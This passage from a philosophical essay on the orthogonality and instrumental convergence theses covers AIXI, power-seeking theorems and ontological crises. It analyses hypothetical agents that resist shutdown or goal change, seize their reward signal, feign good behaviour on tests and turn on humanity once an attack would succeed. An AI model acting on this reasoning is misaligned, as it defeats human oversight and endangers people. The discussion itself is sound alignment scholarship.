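The strong thesis is easier to attack because it concerns how hard it is to build an agent with a given goal. Taylor reads it as saying, roughly, that the shortest program for an agent is as long as the program for its intelligence plus the description of its goal, give or take a constant. A critic could accept that superintelligent paperclip maximizers are possible and argue that they always need something beyond these two parts. One badly designed paperclip maximizer would not prove this, since someone might be able to design a better one. A single reliable correlation would be enough to refute the statistical version. Bostrom expects simple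 goals to be easier to build into a machine than human values, so he has no reason to think all goals are equally likely.

| Version | What would refute it | Is the influence claim enough? |
|---|---|---|
| In principle | A large class of goals that no agent can have at some level of intelligence, beyond the exceptions already granted | No |
| Restricted | A large class of manageable goals that no highly intelligent agent can have | No |
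| Restricted, for AIs that humans could build | A large class of manageable goals that no superintelligence built by humans could have | Only if no choice of starting point could offset the influence |
| Weak | One tractable goal that no highly intelligent agent can have | No |
| Strong | One tractable goal that carries an extra cost in every agent that has it | Only if the influence makes some goals costlier to hold |
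| Statistical | A correlation between goals and intelligence in the systems people build | Yes, if the influence shows up in those systems |

If the determination claim were true, every version of the thesis except the statistical one would be false. Goals and intelligence would still be uncorrelated if all agents wanted the same thing at every level of intelligence.

### The ideal agent AIXI

Defenders of the weak thesis can support it by producing an example. Armstrong's is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner and planner, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it acts, and then receives an observation and a number called the reward. It does not know how the environment works, so it considers every computer program q that might be producing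 what it receives. It follows the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> × (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>)

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub> are the rewards the policy would collect over m cycles if q were running the environment. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI gives more credence to simpler explanations.

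Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons, once, and considers only two programs. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one. The left button therefore scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right button scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI presses the left one. If it had a second press and the first had given no reward, it would discard the shorter program and press the right button.

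According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximizes the total reward an agent should expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. If this total measures intelligence, then by definition no agent scores higher than AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the model as complete, unlike theories that leave the agent's initial beliefs unspecified.

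Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. Someone could send AIXI a reward of 1 for each paperclip, or for each staple, and the formula would work equally well. So the theoretically best agent could have any measurable goal.

But the two AIXIs in this example arguably want the same thing, a high total of r. They make different products because different people control the signal. If the first one could seize the signal and set it to the maximum, it would have no further use for paperclips. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. A critic could therefore say that reward is the only final goal here, and that paperclips and staples are instrumental goals. Arbital similarly concedes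 that a computable version of AIXI can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, so it would be hard to make it care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world.

Wyeth and Hutter offer a partial repair. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and they prove that a best policy exists whenever u is continuous. Continuity means roughly that events in the distant future make very little difference to the score. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent scores 1 − 1/n for pressing a button on day n, and 0 for never pressing it. Waiting one more day to press it always scores higher, but waiting forever scores 0, so no policy is best.

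The utility function is therefore not entirely free, but it can still take many forms. Two of these agents with different utility functions are equally ideal but want different things. This refutes the determination claim, which is about all possible agents, and also refutes diagonality if the convergence is supposed to have no exceptions. However, a history contains only what the agent does and perceives, so even this agent cannot count paperclips that never affect its inputs. Armstrong's other example is less precise but handles such paperclips better. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates future events and advises an obedient agent inside. The supercomputer's forecasts would include paperclips that nobody ever sees.

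A more serious problem is that nobody could build AIXI, because no program can compute its actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the standard version isn't even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on the right action eventually. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, does better than any other agent with the same limits on computing time (t) and program length (l), but its own computing time is of the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup>. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2<sup>l</sup> is roughly 10<sup>301</sup>.

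Taylor objects that arguments from ideal agents don't address the question, because the orthogonality thesis is supposed to cover agents with ordinary limits, which cannot do the calculations that the ideal requires. An argument that begins with perfect rationality has already assumed extreme intelligence. This is a good objection to using AIXI as evidence for the strong thesis, because a formula that ignores limits on computation can't show that one goal takes no more computation to pursue than another. The arguments from ideal agents still count against the determination claim, unless its defenders restrict it to agents with limited resources. Arbital then asks why an ideal agent that protects sentient life should have efficient approximations if one that makes paperclips has none. The question is fair, but the lack of a known reason doesn't prove that there is none.

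### From an unbounded agent to one that could exist

Armstrong tries to close the gap with a thought experiment. Give a super-agent like AIXI some goal G, and set it the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. With unlimited intelligence, it would find the most effective design. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because if it would succeed, then there is a design to be found. According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis must accept all of the following for some goal G:

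1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.
4. A human society with great resources that badly wanted to achieve G could not do it.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
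6. No course of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could produce a highly efficient agent that pursues G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He also says that the last six follow from the first. If no efficient agent with goal G can exist, the super-agent will not find one, so a critic with a good reason to accept the first claim would readily accept the others. The list shows how much the critic is claiming, but the thought experiment depends on the assumption that there is a good design for the super-agent to find.

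The fourth claim is the most useful because we can compare it with experience, and human societies have pursued some very strange projects. But Armstrong allows that a threat from a powerful being might motivate the society, in which case its final goal is to survive and G is only instrumental. The example shows that great ability can serve almost any goal. A critic can accept this and still deny that a highly able agent could want G for its own sake.

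Armstrong proposes a way to turn instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and the threat does not make them less intelligent. He would combine the captor and the captive in one program. A simple part would measure progress towards G and punish a capable part whose main goal is to survive. The whole system would then steer towards G, so by Armstrong's behavioural standard it would have G as its goal. A critic could reply that the capable part would try to disable the simple part instead, and would get better at this as it became smarter.

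*If Anyone Builds It* has a simpler construction, with no captive who might rebel. Suppose a mind could work out how to make a great many tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough. Then another mind is possible in which the same calculations are connected directly to its actions. This assumes that the calculations can be separated from the rest of the mind. Taylor doubts that human minds can be divided so neatly, but the weak thesis requires only one possible mind that can be. The argument seems to me strong against anyone who says that such a mind is impossible, but it doesn't show how hard the separation would be.

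Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis might fail for superintelligent AIs that humans could build. "Incompleteness" means that large categories of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence we could design. "Convergence" means that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis, but its opponents often argue for convergence. Armstrong replies that designers who wanted some other goal would try to prevent convergence if they saw it coming. He also sees no reason why their failures would narrow the range of goals, since accidents and faulty code could just as easily widen it.

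Armstrong also argues from oracles, superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one for G, so the combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. A critic therefore has to argue either that nobody could build an oracle or that nobody could use it this way. Armstrong admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker than his case against convergence, and that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents people could build.

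### The size of the space of minds

Another argument for the weak thesis counts possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible descriptions. The claim that no possible mind wants paperclips is false if even one of them describes a mind that does, so it has that many chances to be false.

But the same reasoning supports the existence of a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital raises this objection and concedes that, on these grounds, a sceptic need accept only an "ultraweak" thesis, under which minds that want paperclips might exist but be feeble, defective or extremely unlikely.

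Geraschenko (2016), in a comment on the Arbital page, used circular preferences to challenge the argument that a powerful paperclip maximizer must be possible because the space of minds is so large. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up where it started. The same argument would imply that a powerful agent could have these preferences, but most people expect that it could not. Geraschenko compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers. Yudkowsky agreed that the argument may be too crude to do more than prompt the right intuition, and said that the case for orthogonality rests on other arguments. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* points out that picturing a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't show that one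 is possible either, since one can also picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, which does not exist.

The better arguments do give a reason to treat wanting paperclips differently from believing bad arithmetic. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong amount of wire and build bridges that fall down. An agent that wants paperclips has as much reason as any other to get its sums right, because its goal affects what it does with the answers, not whether they are correct.

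Circular preferences are a harder case, because they are preferences but still make an agent less effective. Yudkowsky replied that nothing he draws from orthogonality requires agents with circular preferences. Geraschenko worried that intelligence might exclude other goals too, for reasons nobody has discovered yet. If "any goal" means only any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology. He thought there were probably theorems showing that enough intelligence restricts an agent's goals, though he didn't offer one. A critic of the weak thesis needs a theorem that excludes making paperclips.

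### How efficient the agent must be

The phrase "arbitrarily intelligent" is also ambiguous in another way, which came up in an exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky in December 2015. Yudkowsky had recorded a 99% probability for the thesis on its Arbital page. Christiano (2015) asked whether an agent would count as arbitrarily intelligent if it used a very stupid search and an enormous amount of computing power. If so, the thesis implies little about what could happen in a world with limited resources. He thought 99% was "clearly crazy" if the agent also has to be efficient.

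Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal to it in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the paperclip maximizer's relative efficiency must approach 100% as the systems become more sophisticated. With a threshold of 50%, he would call the thesis "very likely", but he still considered 99% confidence in it much too high.

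Christiano suggested several ways in which having a goal might make an agent less efficient. A large mind might have to spend effort to stop its internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, and an agent without a fixed goal could save that effort. Useful algorithms might naturally optimize sensory signals, so that redirecting them to anything else would take a constant share of the agent's resources. Or a system's behaviour might have to reflect its goal at a fixed level of organization, because generic behaviour at that level could not be directed towards a goal not already built into it. A complicated goal would then need at least slightly more work than a simple one. Christiano did not put much weight on any of these. His main reason for doubt was that nobody understands such systems well enough to be 99% sure. He thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was the one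 from unbounded agents, which does not address efficiency.

A small loss of productivity might not matter much. Christiano imagined two projects competing to take over the world. The more productive one wins, and each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% disadvantage would win about 48% of the time. On the same assumptions, a project half as productive would win about 24% of the time, and one a millionth as productive would have practically no chance. Christiano's larger worry was that people can easily argue that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

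To refute Yudkowsky's version, a critic must find a goal that reduces every possible agent's efficiency by more than 5%. For Christiano's version, any loss of efficiency that never shrinks to zero would be enough. A critic could therefore be right that goals and intelligence interact, and could even refute the thesis as Christiano understood it, without giving any reason to expect paperclip maximizers to be weak.

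### From possible to likely

Geraschenko mainly complained that defenders of orthogonality switch between versions of the thesis without noticing, defending a "true-but-useless" version but relying on a "useful-but-implausible" one. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the same charge about the paperclip maximizer. The example shows that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but according to the essay it also depends on an unstated assumption that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection.

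The main statements of the thesis are more careful than this. Arbital says that the thesis has no bearing on what researchers will want to build. *If Anyone Builds It* says that the thesis does not tell us how easy any goal is to instil, and the book leaves that question to a separate argument about training. Armstrong's wording is less careful. His claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that an agent's intelligence is very weak evidence about its goals. His arguments support only the first reading, because showing that a combination is possible does not show how likely it is.

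Tarsney concludes that if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident before releasing a very capable agent that it won't seek power. This modest conclusion follows from possibility alone and does not require goals and intelligence to be uncorrelated.

Critics sometimes treat evidence against the statistical version as if it refuted the weak thesis. Heylighen calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, but his evidence comes from evolved organisms. If he is right, this counts against the statistical version, and perhaps against some forecasts about AI. It doesn't refute the weak thesis, which requires only that some possible mind have values its intelligence doesn't determine.

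Arbital lists some narrower claims that fit the practical dispute better. "Implementation dependence" is the claim that the methods open to human developers can produce both AIs with the values we want and AIs without them. "Value loadability" is the claim that at least one of those methods lets developers choose the goal freely. This claim is stronger than the weak thesis, which would be true even if every goal needed a completely different kind of mind. The opposing claim, "pragmatic inevitability", is that almost all feasible methods lead to AIs that behave as if they had one particular goal. Proving this would not refute the weak thesis, because a brilliant paperclip maximizer could still be possible in principle. But it would mean that developers have little say over an AI's goal.

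## Why different goals can produce the same behaviour

Intelligent agents tend to learn mathematics, stay alive and gather resources. Bostrom expects such similarities even among agents with different final goals. A common objection to the orthogonality thesis is that if intelligence makes agents alike, it must also shape what they want.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving them would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists five such instrumental goals.

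- Self-preservation: an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to make paperclips next year if it still wants paperclips next year, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are for.
- Better technology: an agent with better tools gets more of what it wants from the same materials.
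- Resources: matter, energy and computing time can serve almost any goal. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring equipment to check that it really has 32, if it had nothing better to do.

Bostrom allows exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. An agent may also change its final goals deliberately. If potential partners can inspect its goals and would not otherwise trust its promises, it may gain by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake. This gives the influence claim some support, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such an opportunity. But the goal it adopts would depend on whom it is dealing with, so intelligence alone would not determine that goal.

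*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges goal-content integrity more directly, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting any goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it matters less for predicting an agent that ranks plans by the number of paperclips they lead to. If someone offers to change this agent's goal to making staples, it has to judge the offer by its current goal, and the offer ranks poorly because accepting it would lead to fewer paperclips.

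Bostrom thinks agents are more likely to recognize all these instrumental reasons as they become more intelligent. His thesis therefore implies that intelligence makes agents act more alike. But they would also all protect their own final goals, which keeps those goals different.

### Two maximizers at the fork

In the earlier example of the fork, a far-sighted paperclip maximizer gives up the one paperclip on the left and goes right, to the workshop where it can choose three paperclips or three staples. A far-sighted staple maximizer gives up the one staple on the left and also goes right. The two behave identically until they reach the workshop, where one takes the paperclips and the other takes the staples.

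Intelligence produces this agreement in a version of the example where the staple is on the right-hand path instead of the left. An agent going right now picks up the staple on its way to the workshop. If the agents look only one step ahead, the paperclip maximizer goes left for its paperclip and the staple maximizer goes right for its staple. With more foresight, the paperclip maximizer compares 1 on the left with 3 on the right, and the staple maximizer compares 0 with 4, so both go right. The added foresight makes their first moves the same without changing their utility functions.

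Some goals don't fit the pattern. In the original version, an agent that wants one paperclip and one staple should go left however intelligent it is. The instrumental convergence thesis is a claim about most goals, so it requires some way of counting them.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer one. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and the agent moves between states by acting. An optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible, stands in for high intelligence. They define the power of a state s as

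POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*<sub>R</sub>(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*<sub>R</sub>(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects from s onwards under the reward function R, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly an agent's average ability to achieve the various goals it might have.

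Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has gone left can only stay where it is, so its power is the average reward there, 1/2. An agent in the workshop can choose the better of two final states. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so the agent's power is 2/3.

The result depends on which reward functions we consider likely. If we were certain the agent wanted only what lies on the left, the left would have more power. Turner and colleagues therefore also compare each reward function with its permutations, the functions made by shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three final outcomes at the fork are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of six possible orders.

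| Paperclip and staple (left) | Three paperclips (right) | Three staples (right) | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, and here the right wins by four to two. Their general proof relies on a symmetry. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, with different states in the same arrangement, then swapping the rewards of the matching states turns any reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many permutations favour the right as the left.

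Such models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could end up in several other states, most permutations make one of those the best final state, so most optimal policies avoid shutdown. The theorems also cover harmless behaviour. They suggest, for instance, that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave fewer options.

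These results hold only for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and only where the symmetries exist. Turner and colleagues also give every permutation of the reward function equal weight, although they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

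Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, remove the assumption that the agent is optimal. In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If he picks the outcome with the highest utility, he survives under four of the six permutations, as at the fork. But he doesn't have to be maximizing anything. If his program contains a number from 1 to 6, and he dies only if the number is 1, he survives under five of the six settings.

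These procedures are all "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting redirects them from death to something else. If every setting that leads to death has n altered versions that lead to survival, and none of these versions is counted twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings, because that procedure isn't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that the reward function used in training may not describe the trained agent's goals.

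A retargetable planner is much like the agent that defenders of orthogonality have in mind, since the same machinery can serve many goals. The theorems assume this variety of goals and derive similar behaviour from it. If every agent at a given level of intelligence had the same utility function, we could learn nothing about how those agents behave by counting the permutations. It would therefore be odd to cite the shared behaviour the theorems predict as evidence that agents share a utility function.

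### How much behaviour converges

Philosophers have questioned whether even the behaviour converges as much as Bostrom expects. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. Some reply that a superintelligence could acquire money or technology at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about what the superintelligence desires.

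He tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires he draws at random. In any single decision between two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, often tends to preserve her desires, and tends to choose options that give her more choices later. For example, suppose she can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be her favourite. Other things being equal, she waits nine times out of ten.

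The bias towards options that leave more choices for later fits the theorems, but Gallow argues that it is not a bias towards survival. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and concludes that Bostrom's thesis is "mostly false", though it contains some truth.

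Tarsney tries to defend more of it. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, a lottery being a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even run a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a dead agent is stuck with a single lottery, which it could also have had by staying alive and doing nothing.

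Tarsney and Gallow differ partly over what counts as an outcome. For Tarsney, two routes can lead to the same outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about the route too, since an agent that loves calculating pi might dislike interrupting its work to seize more computers. If an outcome includes the choice that led to it, two options can't share any outcomes, so neither option's range of outcomes can include the other's. Tarsney could still match up different outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but his results would then show only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with the wider range as the other one. Ignoring the route is reasonable for a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips, but less so for an agent with preferences about its own conduct. Tarsney accepts that a strong aversion to seeking power would undermine his strongest result.

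Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first option, because it can reduce the chance of that outcome to zero instead of 1/6. An agent that cares only about achieving one outcome prefers the second, because it can raise the chance of that outcome to 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives the agent more useful power therefore depends on its goals.

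Tarsney expects the thesis to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. The thesis may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

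Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that Turner and colleagues' kind of power-seeking is compatible with any goal, including a selfless desire to benefit humanity.

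Thorstad also criticises counting permutations. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations favour entering it. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that these states are all much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. This is a strong objection to reading "most permutations" as "most agents we are likely to build".

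*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* grants, for the sake of argument, that intelligence places no limits on an agent's goals, but objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. None of these criticisms supports the claim that intelligence determines values, because if intelligent agents behave less alike than Bostrom expects, there is less shared behaviour from which to infer shared values.

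### From shared behaviour to shared values

Two highly intelligent machines might both build more computers and resist being switched off. They may both want power for its own sake, or one may want paperclips and the other staples, and both seek power to make them. To distinguish these explanations, an observer has to find situations in which gaining power would not help a machine make paperclips or staples.

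One way to test whether an agent values something only as a means is to make that thing useless to its goal. If more computers could not lead to a single extra paperclip, a paperclip maximizer would stop building them, but an agent that valued computers for their own sake would carry on. Another test is to offer the end without the means. A paperclip maximizer should accept shutdown if it is sure this would lead to more paperclips than it could ever make itself, whereas an agent whose final goal is survival should refuse. An observer can also watch what an agent does with its resources once saving them has no further use. An agent that wanted money only to buy wire would spend it all before its last chance to buy any.

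These tests assume that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing its goal, since otherwise any reward function could fit the results. They are also hard to carry out for the goals on Bostrom's list. Power is useful for so many things that it is hard to create a situation where a capable agent has no use for it. An intelligent agent might also recognize the test and give whatever response would leave it free to pursue its goal afterwards.

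Bostrom describes a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. Its makers might arrange things so that it can calculate the most decimals by acting morally and promoting human welfare. It would then behave well, but if it ever expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

Suppose that an agent wants only to compute as many digits of pi as possible. Cooperating with people would give it 10<sup>15</sup> digits for certain, while attacking them would give it 10<sup>20</sup> digits if it succeeded and none if it failed. It cooperates while its chance of success is below 1 in 100,000 and attacks once the chance is higher. An increase in its intelligence could raise its chance of success above that threshold. Until then, it might behave exactly like an agent that cares about people. When it attacks, an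 observer might think that intelligence had corrupted its values, although its goal had not changed. Bostrom concludes that it is dangerous to rely on instrumental reasons for good behaviour.

Jessica Taylor notes a related difficulty with people, who can change which of their values they call means and which they call ends while acting much as before. Someone might say they help others because it makes them happy, and later say they look after their own happiness so that they can help others. Taylor thinks it is hard to tell which description is right, because most of what people do is useful for either end. A choice between the two ends might settle it, such as an offer of lasting happiness on condition that the person never helps anyone again. But people rarely face such choices, and they may not know beforehand what they would do.

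The relabelling supports Taylor's doubt that human minds contain a definite set of final goals, separate from the rest of the mind. It doesn't support the idea that intelligent people all have the same final goal, because we can't infer that two people share a goal from behaviour that leaves each person's goal uncertain. Neither the relabelling nor the shared behaviour is enough to establish Nick Land's claim that means eventually become ends, which is about an actual change in what agents want.

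## What happens to a goal when the agent's concepts change

Jessica Taylor's argument from concepts describes one way intelligence might change what an agent wants. Its premises are that a utility function needs an ontology to supply the things it scores, and that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies. Taylor concludes that strong orthogonality is false.

Both premises are plausible. Evolution gave people a desire for food and acceptance long before anyone knew any physics, so those desires can't refer to quantum fields. Learning physics sometimes leaves people unsure how to apply their values, as when they decide that free will is an illusion. But people who learn that bread consists of atoms still want bread. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that an agent often cannot carry its old goal into its new ontology intact. Taylor supports this by saying that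 the known methods for translating goals are unsatisfactory and seem to require unnatural "warps" to make the two ontologies match. She adds that the concept of a paperclip seems most relevant at around human intelligence and may look increasingly unnatural to a more intelligent agent.

### Goals that do not fit in a mind

A simpler argument is that an agent cannot want something it has no concept of. The 2026 essay *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a worm, which cannot want a job, and extends this limit to every agent. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so its model has to leave things out, and some concepts will be too large for it however intelligent it is. The essay applies this only to goals that the agent itself represents. An observer could still describe the worm as trying to spread its genes, although the worm has no concept of a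 gene.

The limit is real, but it doesn't support the determination claim. Suppose the worm can distinguish three conditions: too cold, comfortable and too hot. If a goal is a set of conditions that the worm wants, the worm has 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible goals, including wanting all three conditions and wanting none. An agent that distinguishes 20 conditions has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. More intelligent agents therefore have more possible goals, whereas the determination claim allows them only one.

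An agent can also want something without holding all of it in mind. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that he values the happiness of people he will never meet or think about. To choose between two actions, he only needs to know how their effects differ, so he can ignore everyone neither action affects. A utility function that adds up the happiness of eight billion people is short to write down, though nobody could calculate its value.

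Bostrom describes a milder effect of limited memory. If part of an agent's utility function takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it. A larger memory would weaken that reason, so capability influences the goal in this case. But what the agent deletes also depends on what its goal contained and on the situations it expects to meet.

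### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal has no clear meaning. His example is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can't tell which states it should prefer. AIXI avoids such crises because it cares only about its inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers want an agent to change the world, not to manipulate its own reward signal.

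He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends only on the new state. When the agent replaces its model, the possible actions and observations stay the same, and only the hidden states change.

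De Blanc's method is to find a map φ from the new states to the old ones. For each new state s and old state t, φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to t. If U<sub>0</sub> is the old utility function, the new one is

U<sub>1</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>t</sub> φ(t | s) × U<sub>0</sub>(t)

so each new state gets the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

De Blanc chooses φ by comparing how the two models behave, ignoring the names of their states. He adds a second map, from the old states to the new ones, and measures how well each model can simulate the other. The agent can predict the result of an action directly in the new model. It can also translate its present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. Good maps make the two predictions agree. De Blanc measures their disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard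 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the direct prediction is certain and the indirect prediction gives the same outcome a probability of p, the divergence is log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total disagreement as small as it can, where the total includes both directions of simulation and the observations.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column uses the same map for a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

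| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The match can't be perfect, because five squares can't be paired one-to-one with four. For example, in the new model, an agent that moves right from the first square reaches the second. The detour gives this outcome a probability of only 0.715, which adds about 0.48 bits to the total.

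The agent that wanted the right end of the corridor still wants the right end, as most people would expect. But in the old corridor the right end was also the fourth square from the left, and in the new one these are different squares. De Blanc admits that the agent might conceivably stop one square short of the end. The old utility function doesn't settle this, because both descriptions used to pick out the same square. The result is worse for the agent that wanted the third square. It now gives the middle square a utility of about 0.5, so it would be roughly indifferent between standing there and taking an even chance of getting the fourth square or something worthless, a trade-off its old goal didn't imply.

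### When two translations fit equally well

In some cases, de Blanc's criterion cannot choose between two maps. For example, an agent might want a coin to be heads up under a cup it can never lift. It can leave the coin alone or turn it over. The agent then adopts a new theory in which the object is a small magnet with its north side either up or down. Turning the object over swaps the two states in either model, and the agent sees the same cup whatever it does.

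One map equates north-up with heads, and the other equates it with tails. Both reproduce every prediction exactly, so each has a total disagreement of zero. Suppose the old theory did not indicate which side of the coin was up, but the new theory implies that the magnet's north side is up. On the first map, leaving the magnet alone has a utility of 1 and turning it over has a utility of 0. On the second map, these values are reversed. More intelligence would not help the agent choose, because both maps predict equally well. The tie would disappear if the agent could lift the cup, or if it remembered putting the coin there heads up.

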